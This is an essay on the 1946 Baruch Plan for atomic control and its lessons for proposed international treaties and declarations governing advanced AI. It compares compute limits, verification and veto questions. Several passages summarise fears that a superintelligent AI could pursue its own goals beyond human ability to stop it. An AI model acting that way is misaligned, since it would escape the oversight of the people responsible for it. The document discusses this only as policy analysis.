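# The collapse of the Baruch Plan and what it shows about plans for international control of AI

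## The Baruch Plan and its rejection, 1945 to 1949

The Baruch Plan was a United States proposal for the international control of atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented it to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. A new international body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb. The United States, then the only country with atomic weapons, would give them up once that system was working. On 19 June the Soviet Union responded with a plan that required the bombs to be given up before the controls were set up. The two governments never agreed, and in August 1949, with the talks still nominally open, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

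Artificial intelligence has revived interest in the episode. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, searched the years from 1943 to 1951 for lessons about governing new technologies, including AI. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, an article from Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first bombs, quotes the historian Nic Lewis asking, "Are we in September 1945, for AI?" Several groups have published plans for states to limit or jointly govern the most capable AI. "Control" here means control of a technology by agreement among states, not the techniques a laboratory uses to restrain a model. Whether such plans would fail for the same reasons depends on exactly what the two sides proposed and refused in 1946. Those details are easy to get wrong, and even good accounts misreport the final vote.

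### Uranium, plutonium and power stations

An atomic bomb gets its energy from a chain reaction, in which the nuclei of heavy atoms absorb neutrons and split, releasing energy and more neutrons that split further nuclei. Very few materials can sustain a chain reaction fast enough for an explosion. In 1946 the two that mattered were uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, so a bomb-maker has to separate it from the much more common uranium-238 in large industrial plants. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, but it forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A third material, uranium-233, which is made from thorium, was then only a theoretical possibility. A government without uranium or thorium therefore could not make a bomb, however much its scientists knew. The planners of 1946 also believed that good ore was scarce. They knew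 of only a few rich sources, such as the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. Summerscales notes that uranium did not turn out to be more plentiful until the 1950s.

A nuclear power station runs the same chain reaction as a bomb, but slowly and steadily, and turns the heat into electricity. It needs the same ore, much of the same processing and the same expertise, and it makes plutonium as it runs. A country with a civil atomic industry has most of what it needs for a military one. The Americans therefore considered a simple ban inadequate, because a treaty against bombs alone would leave its signatories with plants that could make the material for them. Baruch told the United Nations that a government which seized a peaceful plant on its own soil might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Banning the plants as well would have meant giving up the electricity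 and the radioactive tracers that doctors and researchers wanted.

### The Security Council veto

The Security Council is the United Nations body with the main responsibility for keeping the peace, and it can order sanctions or military action. In 1946 it had eleven members. Six were elected for limited terms, and five were permanent: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Each permanent member could block any decision of substance by voting against it, a power known as the veto.

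If the Security Council was to punish violations of an atomic treaty, any permanent member could veto its own punishment, and the permanent members were the countries most likely to build bombs. But the Soviet Union saw the veto as protection, because it expected the other members to side with Washington.

### From Hiroshima to the UN Atomic Energy Commission

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. Some people who knew about the bomb had already been thinking about international control. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks, and a committee under Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, discussed the question in May 1945.

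Public diplomacy began in the autumn. On 15 November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, the two countries that had worked with the United States on the bomb, declared that they would share basic atomic science with all nations. They would withhold industrial know-how until there were safeguards, because much of it applied to both power and weapons. They also asked the United Nations to set up a commission. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress and one of the fullest chronologies of the affair, Wu (1972) treats this declaration as the foundation for everything that followed.

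The Soviet Union joined the effort at a conference in Moscow in December 1945, where the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers, James Byrnes, Ernest Bevin and Vyacheslav Molotov, agreed on the text of a resolution to create the commission. They published it on 27 December. The Soviet side contributed a clause that made the commission answerable on security matters to the Security Council, where the veto applied. The General Assembly, in which every UN member has a vote, passed the text unchanged and without dissent on 24 January 1946. According to a wire report in Papers Past's *U.N.O. and Atomic Energy*, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, welcomed it as "the first important act" in the UN's efforts for peace.

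The UN Atomic Energy Commission had twelve seats, one for each member of the Security Council and one for Canada. The Assembly asked it for proposals on four matters:

- the exchange of basic scientific information for peaceful ends
- control of atomic energy to the extent needed to keep its use peaceful
- the elimination of atomic weapons, and of other weapons of mass destruction, from national arsenals
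- safeguards, "by way of inspection and other means", to protect states that complied against those that did not

Under the resolution, the work was to proceed in separate stages, each building the confidence needed for the next. The resolution left open whether the elimination of weapons or the safeguards would come first, so both sides could find their own priorities in it.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the choice of Baruch

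The United States now needed a policy. On 7 January 1946 Byrnes had appointed a committee of five to draft one, chaired by Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State. Its members included General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, and two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Acheson wanted technical advice, so the committee appointed a Board of Consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power agency. Three of the other members came from industry, and the fourth was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos. The Board's report was mainly Oppenheimer's work.

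The resulting report, the State Department's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), soon became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The consultants did not believe that inspectors could monitor national atomic industries around the world, so they proposed that an Atomic Development Authority own the mines, run the dangerous plants and license the rest. They offered this "not as a final plan, but as a place to begin" (quoted in Wu). The government released the report in late March.

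By then Truman had chosen someone else to negotiate. Baruch, whom he named on 18 March, was 75, had made a fortune in finance and had advised presidents of both parties. Truman seems to have chosen him mainly because Congress trusted him. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing once Baruch had given written assurance that there would be no disclosures without safeguards and no agreement without the consent of Congress.

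Baruch was unhappy that the report was already public, since it threatened to make him what he called a "messenger boy". He went to Truman and Byrnes and left satisfied that his own views would count. Acheson's committee and Lilienthal's consultants declined to go on working under him, partly because they wanted to remain free to object, so the people who had designed the plan did not negotiate it. Baruch kept the Authority at the centre of the plan but, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, left more room for private industry in mining and refining. His largest additions were punishments for violators and a rule that these could not be vetoed.

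### The two proposals of June 1946

Baruch presented the plan at the Commission's opening session on 14 June. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces the speech in full. It begins with its best-known line, about a choice "between the quick and the dead", but most of it is fairly practical. The Authority would control or own all dangerous activities, and would license and inspect the others. It would do its own research, even on explosives, so that it knew enough to recognise misuse. Once an adequate system was in "effective operation", with punishments in place, the manufacture of bombs would stop, existing bombs would be disposed of under the treaty, and the Authority would have full information on how to produce atomic energy. Baruch gave no dates for these steps, because the treaty's charter would fix the stages.

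Baruch was more exact about punishment, listing offences that should carry penalties as "immediate and certain" as possible. These included illegal possession of a bomb or material suitable for one, seizure of a plant belonging to the Authority, and wilful interference with the Authority's work. He then said of the Security Council, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

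Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative on the Security Council, presented a draft convention of eight articles on 19 June (English text at the Marxists Internet Archive). The parties would promise never to use atomic weapons, prohibit their production and storage, and destroy every complete or incomplete weapon within three months of the convention's entry into force. Within six months they would pass laws providing severe punishment for violators. No article covered inspection. Gromyko proposed a separate committee to study how to secure compliance, including by sanctions, and another to arrange the exchange of scientific information.

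The convention would take effect only after the Security Council had approved it, so any permanent member could veto it at the outset. Gromyko hardly mentioned the American plan except on the subject of the veto. When asked afterwards what he had meant, he replied that the veto "should be retained in any circumstances", according to the wire report in Papers Past's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*.

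| | Baruch Plan, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko Plan, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspection** | The Authority owns or manages dangerous activities, licenses and inspects the rest, and its staff have a right of access | None in the draft convention; a committee would study how to secure compliance |
| **Order of steps** | Control system first, in stages; bomb production ends and existing bombs go once the system works | Ban first; the parties destroy all bombs within three months of entry into force; controls follow |
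| **Veto** | No veto over the punishment of violators | The veto stays, and the convention itself needs the Security Council's approval |
| **Penalties** | The treaty fixes penalties for listed offences | Each state punishes violators under its own laws, which it passes within six months; a committee would study sanctions |

Over the next three years of talks, the two governments disagreed about three things. The first was inspection, and whether an international body should own dangerous plants or only check on them. The second was the order in which each side would disclose, hand over or destroy what it had. The third was the veto, and with it the question of who would punish a violator.

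The historian Joseph Nogee, whom Wu quotes, considered the Gromyko Plan "no plan at all". He thought it was only a few principles with proposals for more committees, and deliberately vague about control. That is hard to dispute for the plan as it stood in June 1946. The Soviets later added substance to their position, but never enough to satisfy the Americans.

### Deadlock, July to December 1946

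Most of the Commission's other members liked Baruch's proposals. Britain's delegate endorsed immediate penalties, and the delegates of China and Mexico praised the plan and spoke against the veto. In July, however, Gromyko told the committee working out a control system that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". The committee put off its discussions and waited for the scientists.

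The scientists on the Scientific and Technical Committee reached limited agreement. They considered only whether control was technically possible and left politics out. On 2 October the committee reported that it had found nothing in the available facts to suggest that effective control was technologically unfeasible. It also confirmed that most stages of peaceful atomic work were also stages in making a weapon. It identified the points at which material might go missing but recommended no particular safeguards. Nearly all its information came from what the United States had chosen to publish, and for that reason the Soviet member called the conclusions "hypothetical and conditional".

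Relations between the two governments were getting worse, and both were still working on bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by the middle of the year Washington was negotiating largely for show. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable.

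Baruch then pushed for a decision. The Commission had resolved on 13 November to report to the Security Council by the end of the year, and on 5 December he proposed findings and recommendations for that report. From 17 December Gromyko took no part in the discussion, saying he needed more time to study the proposals. The others went ahead, and by 27 December a working committee had approved everything except the passages on the veto, which it left to the full Commission.

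### The vote of 30 December 1946

The Commission met at Lake Success, outside New York, on 30 December. Kihss (1946), in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*, covered the session for the *New York Herald Tribune*. Gromyko spoke first. He objected that the report did not place the control system within the Security Council and that its veto clauses in effect rewrote the UN Charter. He also argued that a ban on atomic weapons should come first. He asked the Commission to return to Baruch's text of 5 December and discuss it item by item. The Australians answered that this would throw away six months of work.

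Gromyko did concede that day that an inspection body could take its everyday decisions by majority, with no veto, as Molotov had already said in the General Assembly. But in the same speech he again asked for a convention banning the weapons without delay, on the lines of his June draft, whereas the report made the ban one part of a single treaty on control. Kihss was therefore too hopeful in concluding that the veto over punishments was "the only major item of divergence" left.

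At 3.27 in the afternoon, ten members voted for the report: the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and nobody voted against.

The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) cabled its government at 6.25 that evening that the Commission had approved the report by ten votes with two abstentions. Five days later, Truman (1947), in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch as U.S. Representative*, congratulated Baruch on the proposal's acceptance "by the Commission". Some later writers have mistakenly placed this vote in the Security Council, including Zaidi and Dafoe, who add that the two abstentions amounted to "an effective veto". The Commission decided by simple majority, and its rules gave the permanent members no veto, according to a note in *Atomic Energy Commission* (1947),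 a summary in the journal *International Organization*.

Some accounts also confuse the date of the approval. Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, and a US Department of Energy history that describes the Soviet abstention both say the Commission approved the plan on 31 December. The confusion probably comes from the report's covering letter to the Security Council, which is listed with that date in the agenda of the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947).

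The Soviet Union did not stop the majority from recommending the plan on 30 December, but the plan could go no further without Soviet agreement. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and the recommendation went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### From the vote to the Soviet bomb

Baruch resigned at once, regarding his task as complete. The Security Council took up the report early in 1947 but could not agree on it, and in March it sent the whole subject back to the Commission and asked for a second report.

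In June 1947 the Soviet Union finally offered proposals on inspection. An International Control Commission, with its own staff, would periodically inspect mines and atomic plants, which would remain under national control. The majority still wanted international management, and it rejected both these proposals and a list of Soviet amendments to the first report. In September ten members again voted for the second report, but this time the Soviet Union voted against and only Poland abstained. The Security Council, busy with Palestine and with India and Pakistan, did not discuss it. In its third report, in May 1948, the UN Atomic Energy Commission conceded that the negotiations had reached an impasse.

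The Soviet Union cast its formal veto only in the summer of 1948, against a Security Council resolution to approve the three reports. That autumn the General Assembly backed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, and insisted that the Commission continue its talks, but the Assembly's resolutions were not binding. By this time Soviet forces had closed the land routes to West Berlin, and within a year the United States and its allies had signed the North Atlantic Treaty.

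The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, surprising most American intelligence officers and military planners. Groves had expected the Soviet Union to need another ten or twenty years, and the belief that the American monopoly would last had made it easier for the United States to insist on the plan unchanged in 1946. Bush and Conant had been much more accurate when they advised Stimson in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The American stockpile had meanwhile grown from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100. In November 1949 the General Assembly agreed to suspend the Commission's work.

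## The AI control plans that invite the comparison

Private groups, not governments, have written the AI plans that most resemble the Baruch Plan. The closest in form is a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, published in November 2025. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published Plan A, a scenario describing a deal between the United States and China. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI campaigns for a treaty modeled on the 1946 plan.

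Governments have been more cautious. By early December 2026 they had produced a joint declaration, a set of voluntary commitments and two calls for a wider agreement. None of these obliges a state to admit foreign inspectors.

### Compute, training runs and superintelligence

Compute is the computing power, mainly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. A training run creates a model by processing huge amounts of data and gradually adjusting the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Superintelligence is AI that is substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks.

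Compute has roughly the role in these plans that uranium had in the Baruch Plan. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, which is well above 10²⁴ for the largest models. A leading model takes thousands of expensive chips, and their supply chain runs through only a few companies, so the planners hope that governments could find and track the chips.

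### The MIRI draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want governments to halt the development of superintelligence until it can proceed safely, which they think could take decades. They mainly fear that such a system would have goals of its own and that nobody could stop it. They think even a ten per cent chance of human extinction would justify the halt, so readers need not share their pessimism to accept the proposal.

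The United States and China would lead the coalition. If the United States stopped alone, the authors estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years, so the agreement has to reach every country. The authors expect the two governments to use their influence to bring in most of the others, offering access to AI infrastructure and sanctioning countries that hold out.

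The agreement's central provision is a limit on training. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is below what developers have already used, although people could keep using existing models. The authors put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴, and they class both as only near the frontier of 2025. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they would allow the coalition to change it.

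To enforce the limit, the coalition would locate the world's existing AI chips, track new ones as they leave the factory, and monitor how their owners use them. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

A limit on compute alone would not work for long. Better algorithms have cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without permission. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone made training about seven times more efficient. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research that would lead to more capable general AI or make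 the agreement harder to verify. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", and they would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They think compliance would be practical to check because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

Baruch's Authority would have done its own weapons research, but under the MIRI draft agreement nobody would do the equivalent work at first. The draft includes an internationally monitored development project only as one of the possible conditions for lifting the halt.

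An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks. The authors acknowledge drawbacks: the United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections might expose secrets, and some governments might abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. They also wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. They suggest starting with measures that build confidence and transparency, and adding the more burdensome parts as political support grows.

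That gradual approach may take longer than the plan allows. Scher and colleagues considered their controls technically sufficient if governments adopted them at once, and they wanted the halt to come before AI could automate AI research. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the prime minister on 29 November 2026 that companies were already using AI to build their next models. It saw evidence that this was speeding up development, according to passages reproduced in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), but called it highly uncertain how far the process would go. If a dangerous model already exists when the halt begins, the coalition would have to control how people run it as well as limit training. Scher and colleagues say this would take more invasive measures than the ones they propose.

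### Plan A

The MIRI draft agreement would hold off superintelligence for as long as safety requires, whereas Plan A would build it slowly. AI Futures' *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, recommends Plan A and imagines a world that adopts it. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. Developers make all AI research public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and they then increase their systems' capabilities slowly and together. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. Each of the two countries can destroy the other's AI computing power. *AI 2040* calls this situation mutually assured compute destruction and recommends that governments enter it deliberately.

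Plan A presents this as a recommendation, not as the expected outcome. An earlier scenario by the same team, *AI 2027*, has the race end in human extinction or in a few people holding irreversible power. Plan A predicts only what would follow if governments carried out its recommendations. It is written as a story on the grounds that most AI policies look better in outline than in detail. Anyone who tries to write a plausible account of a policy succeeding, it argues, soon finds the steps that do not work. This is a good discipline, but a story in which both governments agree to the deal cannot show that they would. The opening date of 2029 could also be too late, since Plan A says companies will probably build AI that is smarter than humans within one to ten years. It says the date was picked only because a scenario needs one, and it calls for something like the plan soon.

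The two plans take opposite approaches to research. Scher and colleagues would restrict the most important work on algorithms, because every improvement lets a developer do more with fewer chips. The AI Futures plan calls for publishing it. The AI Futures team wants each country to see what the others are doing and to enforce limits on it, and is as worried about one company or person controlling the only superintelligence as about losing control of it altogether. Publication reduces both risks, but it also gives better methods to anyone with hidden chips. Despite the disagreement, Scher and colleagues thank Larsen and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures team for comments on their draft.

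Plan A also departs from the American policy of November 1945, which required safeguards before sharing know-how. Under Plan A, openness about research is one of the safeguards.

### The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI

The Coalition is the only one of the three that explicitly models itself on the Baruch Plan. Its president, the activist Rufo Guerreschi, convened it in 2024. *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (Guerreschi, 2025) dates the launch to 18 December 2024.

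The Coalition's plan keeps the scope of the original Baruch Plan. The Trustless Computing Association's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* says the American proposal sought international control of all dangerous research, arsenals, facilities and supply chains. The Association, which Guerreschi also founded, wants an equally strong intergovernmental organisation for AI, with a federal structure.

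The coalition's plan would change how states arrive at the treaty. In *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, an appeal for funds, Guerreschi promised to avoid the failures of 1946 through a "more effective and inclusive treaty-making model". The campaign group PauseAI, a coalition member, was more specific in *CBPAI*, a short chat post that gave the aim as adapting the old principles "to prevent vetoes and geopolitical tensions". The post is weak evidence for how a treaty would work, but it suggests that the members blame the veto for much of what went wrong.

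In practice the campaign has become less inclusive than this sounds. Early in 2026 Guerreschi described an effort to reach about a dozen people who might persuade President Trump to lead a treaty jointly with China's president, Xi Jinping. He argued that a treaty among a hundred other countries would not matter without those two, and so "it is all in the hands of two men". His argument is realistic about power, and Scher and colleagues reason in much the same way. But a process that starts with two leaders seems unlikely to give other states much say in the design.

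The Coalition is small, with ten non-governmental organisations and more than forty advisers. The $60,000 it had raised came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But Guerreschi names several prominent people outside it who have also brought up the Baruch Plan as a model for AI, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who called it "an important avenue to explore".

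### What governments had put forward by December 2026

The United States has so far dealt with its own companies and not with other states. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and a group of technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes it as focused mainly on self-regulation. The accord's title is misleading for readers who take "Super Intelligence" in its ordinary sense, because the administration now uses the term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

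The accord has since become a little more concrete. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

France led a declaration among states and companies, the Paris Call of 9 November. It came out of a meeting that President Macron hosted at the Élysée, which published it as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, and rapid alerts about serious incidents. Developers also promise to build in ways of shutting their models down, including during training. The commitment to outside evaluation is weaker, since developers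 need to support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". National authorities would do the supervising, so the declaration creates nothing like the Atomic Development Authority.

Counts of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies and notes that the text remains open to others. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the company Sakana AI. By 23 November, Macron was speaking of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The French and Dutch versions of the text include verification among the areas that need urgent results, but the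 Canadian version does not.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the declaration at the start, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. She also reported a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks force, and it indeed sets no shared limits on risk. Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept its principles before selling in a market. That requirement would give the declaration some force, but it is not one of its terms.

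UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a broader, multilateral framework for managing AI risks. On 23 November, at the end of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, he called on member states to begin discussing one. He wanted them to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Countries that lack the means to apply these measures would get help.

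Guterres took the subject to the Security Council the next day. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" and named nuclear energy among the technologies that had earned public trust because governments held their makers to account. He repeated his call for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but for AI in general he wanted states to build on two existing UN bodies, a scientific panel and a forum for dialogue. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so someone else will have to pursue the framework.

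The British proposal is the newest. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI, and said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for it:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
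- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

In the transcript that Byrne published, Burnham said the independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". This is the closest any government proposal has come to resident inspectors, though Burnham did not say who would appoint the experts or what would happen if a company refused. He called the principles "the start of a conversation". The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. The leaders' summit in Manchester will follow on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027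 G20 Summit* (2026), a few days after Guterres's year runs out. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces an AI law at home.

All three unofficial plans depend on a deal between Washington and Beijing, and none of these official initiatives is such a deal. The Coalition had hoped to get one through direct talks, and Guerreschi counted four meetings between Trump and Xi planned for 2026. The Manchester Compact would at least go before the G20, which includes both countries.

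### Which plans could repeat the disputes of 1946

An AI plan can repeat the disputes of 1946 only if it has terms on inspection, the order of steps and who decides, and the official texts have almost none. They are more like the General Assembly's resolution of January 1946, which both sides could support because it left the order of steps open. Eighteen leaders could sign the Paris Call without deciding whether they would admit foreign inspectors. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that a stricter agreement is possible, and no evidence that it would fail as the Baruch Plan did.

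The comparison with 1946 applies mainly to the MIRI draft agreement and Plan A, under which governments would accept verification and give up a lead. It applies more loosely to the Coalition, which has clearer views on how to reach a treaty than on what the treaty would contain.

| | Binding inspection | Staged surrender of a lead | Rule for decisions or punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MIRI draft agreement** | Yes: inspectors at monitored chip facilities | Yes: restrictions phase in, and the US gives up its lead | Executive Council, at first only the US and China |
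| **Plan A** | Yes: verification, together with public research | Yes: leaders publish their research while others catch up | Each country can destroy the other's AI computing power |
| **Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI** | An aim: a strong international body | Left to the treaty-makers | An aim: no vetoes |
| **White House accord** | No: companies hire outside auditors | No | No: voluntary |
| **Paris Call** | No: outside evaluation "where appropriate" | No | No |
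| **UN framework** | Not yet: a call for independent oversight | No | Not yet |
| **Manchester Compact** | Not yet: a proposal for independent experts | No | Not yet |

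## Inspection and international ownership in 1946

The MIRI draft agreement relies on inspectors to watch facilities that stay in national or private hands. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report considered the same approach for atomic energy and rejected it. Early in 1946, most people who thought about controlling the bomb assumed that governments would promise not to build one and that an international agency would send inspectors to check. The report's consultants started with that assumption too, but after several weeks' work they agreed unanimously that such a system offered "no prospect of security" and designed the Atomic Development Authority instead.

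### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

Inspectors at a national plant would have had to judge intentions, because peaceful and military work overlapped so much that a legal factory would look like an illegal one until somebody diverted the material. The consultants did not trust any single checkpoint to catch a diversion, and thought every stage from the raw material to the weapon would need some control.

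In their report, which the State Department published, the consultants quoted an estimate that inspecting one diffusion plant, a factory that separates uranium-235 by forcing uranium gas through porous barriers, would take 300 people. The inspectors would check accounts and instruments, question staff of every rank, and keep track of where the country's scientists and probably its students were working. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else. They also doubted that good scientists would take the job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". They thought it might attract the sort of men who had joined the squads enforcing Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol.

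An agency that only inspected would also fall behind the technology. Its staff could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were hard to hide because they were enormous and used huge amounts of power, but the consultants pointed out that this was "not a law of nature".

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that inspection alone would fail mainly because of rivalry between governments. If each country ran its own plants, each would suspect the others of preparing a bomb and would therefore have a reason to start secret work of its own. Hiring more inspectors would not remove that suspicion.

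Judging by later experience, the consultants seem to have been too pessimistic about inspecting declared sites and about right on hidden ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, regulates and inspects the industry but does not own it, and Summerscales describes it as a weaker version of the Authority. Olli Heinonen, who once ran the agency's inspections, writes in the foreword to *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons* by Jones (2018) that verifying declared used fuel is fairly straightforward and that inspectors would probably notice if a large amount went missing. Secret installations are still the weak point. The agency depended heavily on intelligence from governments to find a reactor in Syria and an enrichment plant at Fordow in Iran.

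### From the mine to the reactor

Under the consultants' plan, nations would give up all dangerous work and leave it to the Authority. The consultants called an activity dangerous if it helped solve one of three problems: finding the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, or making a weapon from either. A government that did any of this work on its own would be breaking the treaty, whatever its reasons.

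Control would begin with the ore. The Authority's geologists would continually survey the world's uranium and thorium, and the Authority would own or lease every useful deposit and do all the mining. Thorium cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, but a country with a fair amount of uranium could use it to make more explosive material, so the consultants included thorium in case some uranium escaped control.

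Under an inspection system, if a government opened a uranium mine and said the ore was for power stations, inspectors would have to find out whether this was true. Under the Authority, the ore's purpose would not matter, because the mine itself would be illegal. The consultants called opening such a mine a "red light".

The ore would go from the mines to the Authority's own refineries, which would reduce it to metal or salt. The Authority would keep the stockpile and sell by-products such as vanadium and radium through normal commercial channels.

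The consultants considered the plants that made bomb material the most dangerous part of the industry. These were separation plants like those at Oak Ridge and plutonium reactors like those at Hanford, in Washington State. The Authority would build and run all of them, spreading them among nations so that no country would gain too much by seizing those on its soil. As with mines, an attempt by anyone else to build such a plant would be a warning sign. Only the Authority would be allowed to do research on atomic explosives.

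Nations and companies could do the rest under licence. They could run small research reactors, make radioactive tracers and, after some years, operate power stations on fuel from the Authority's plants. The Authority would review the designs. A licensed power station should have no room for extra uranium or thorium, which the reactor would convert into new bomb material, and operators should be unable to make room by removing iron or lead parts. Because the Authority would own the fuel and lease it out, its engineers would have a right to visit. They would come often and give technical advice, and the consultants expected them to learn more this way than ordinary inspectors would.

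Large-scale inspection would remain only for raw materials. If the Authority suspected secret work somewhere its staff had no right to enter, it would have to make a case to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the government for access. The consultants admitted that this idea raised "a host of questions".

The main benefit of the design was early warning. Acheson and Conant thought of the plan chiefly as a "warning device", according to Wu. Other governments could act when they saw an illegal mine or reactor, without waiting for proof that anyone wanted a bomb. Ownership made a secret mine easy to interpret once it was found, but did much less to help find it. The Authority therefore needed the right to survey any region, and to return when geologists learned more. The consultants hoped that this need would shrink as surveyors ruled areas out. But prospectors later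 found uranium in places where nobody had expected it in 1946, so the area to survey would have kept growing.

### Denatured fuel

The consultants did not want the Authority to monopolise atomic power, and they thought they could share it safely by denaturing nuclear fuel, much as manufacturers denature alcohol by adding something that makes it undrinkable. They proposed adding another isotope of the same element, whose atoms have a different number of neutrons. They believed the mixture would still run a reactor but would be no use for a bomb by any method then known. Isotopes of an element behave alike chemically, so a government could not remove the addition by ordinary chemistry. It would need a plant like those at Oak Ridge, though smaller.

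The offer of licensed reactors to national industries depended on this idea. The consultants calculated that every kilowatt from a licensed power station would require about one kilowatt from the Authority's own reactors, which would make the fuel, so nations could have about half of all atomic power. They thought a government that seized the fuel from one licensed station might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs. Time magazine called the statement on denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report. That is an exaggeration, because the Authority would have kept the mines and the production plants even without denaturing.

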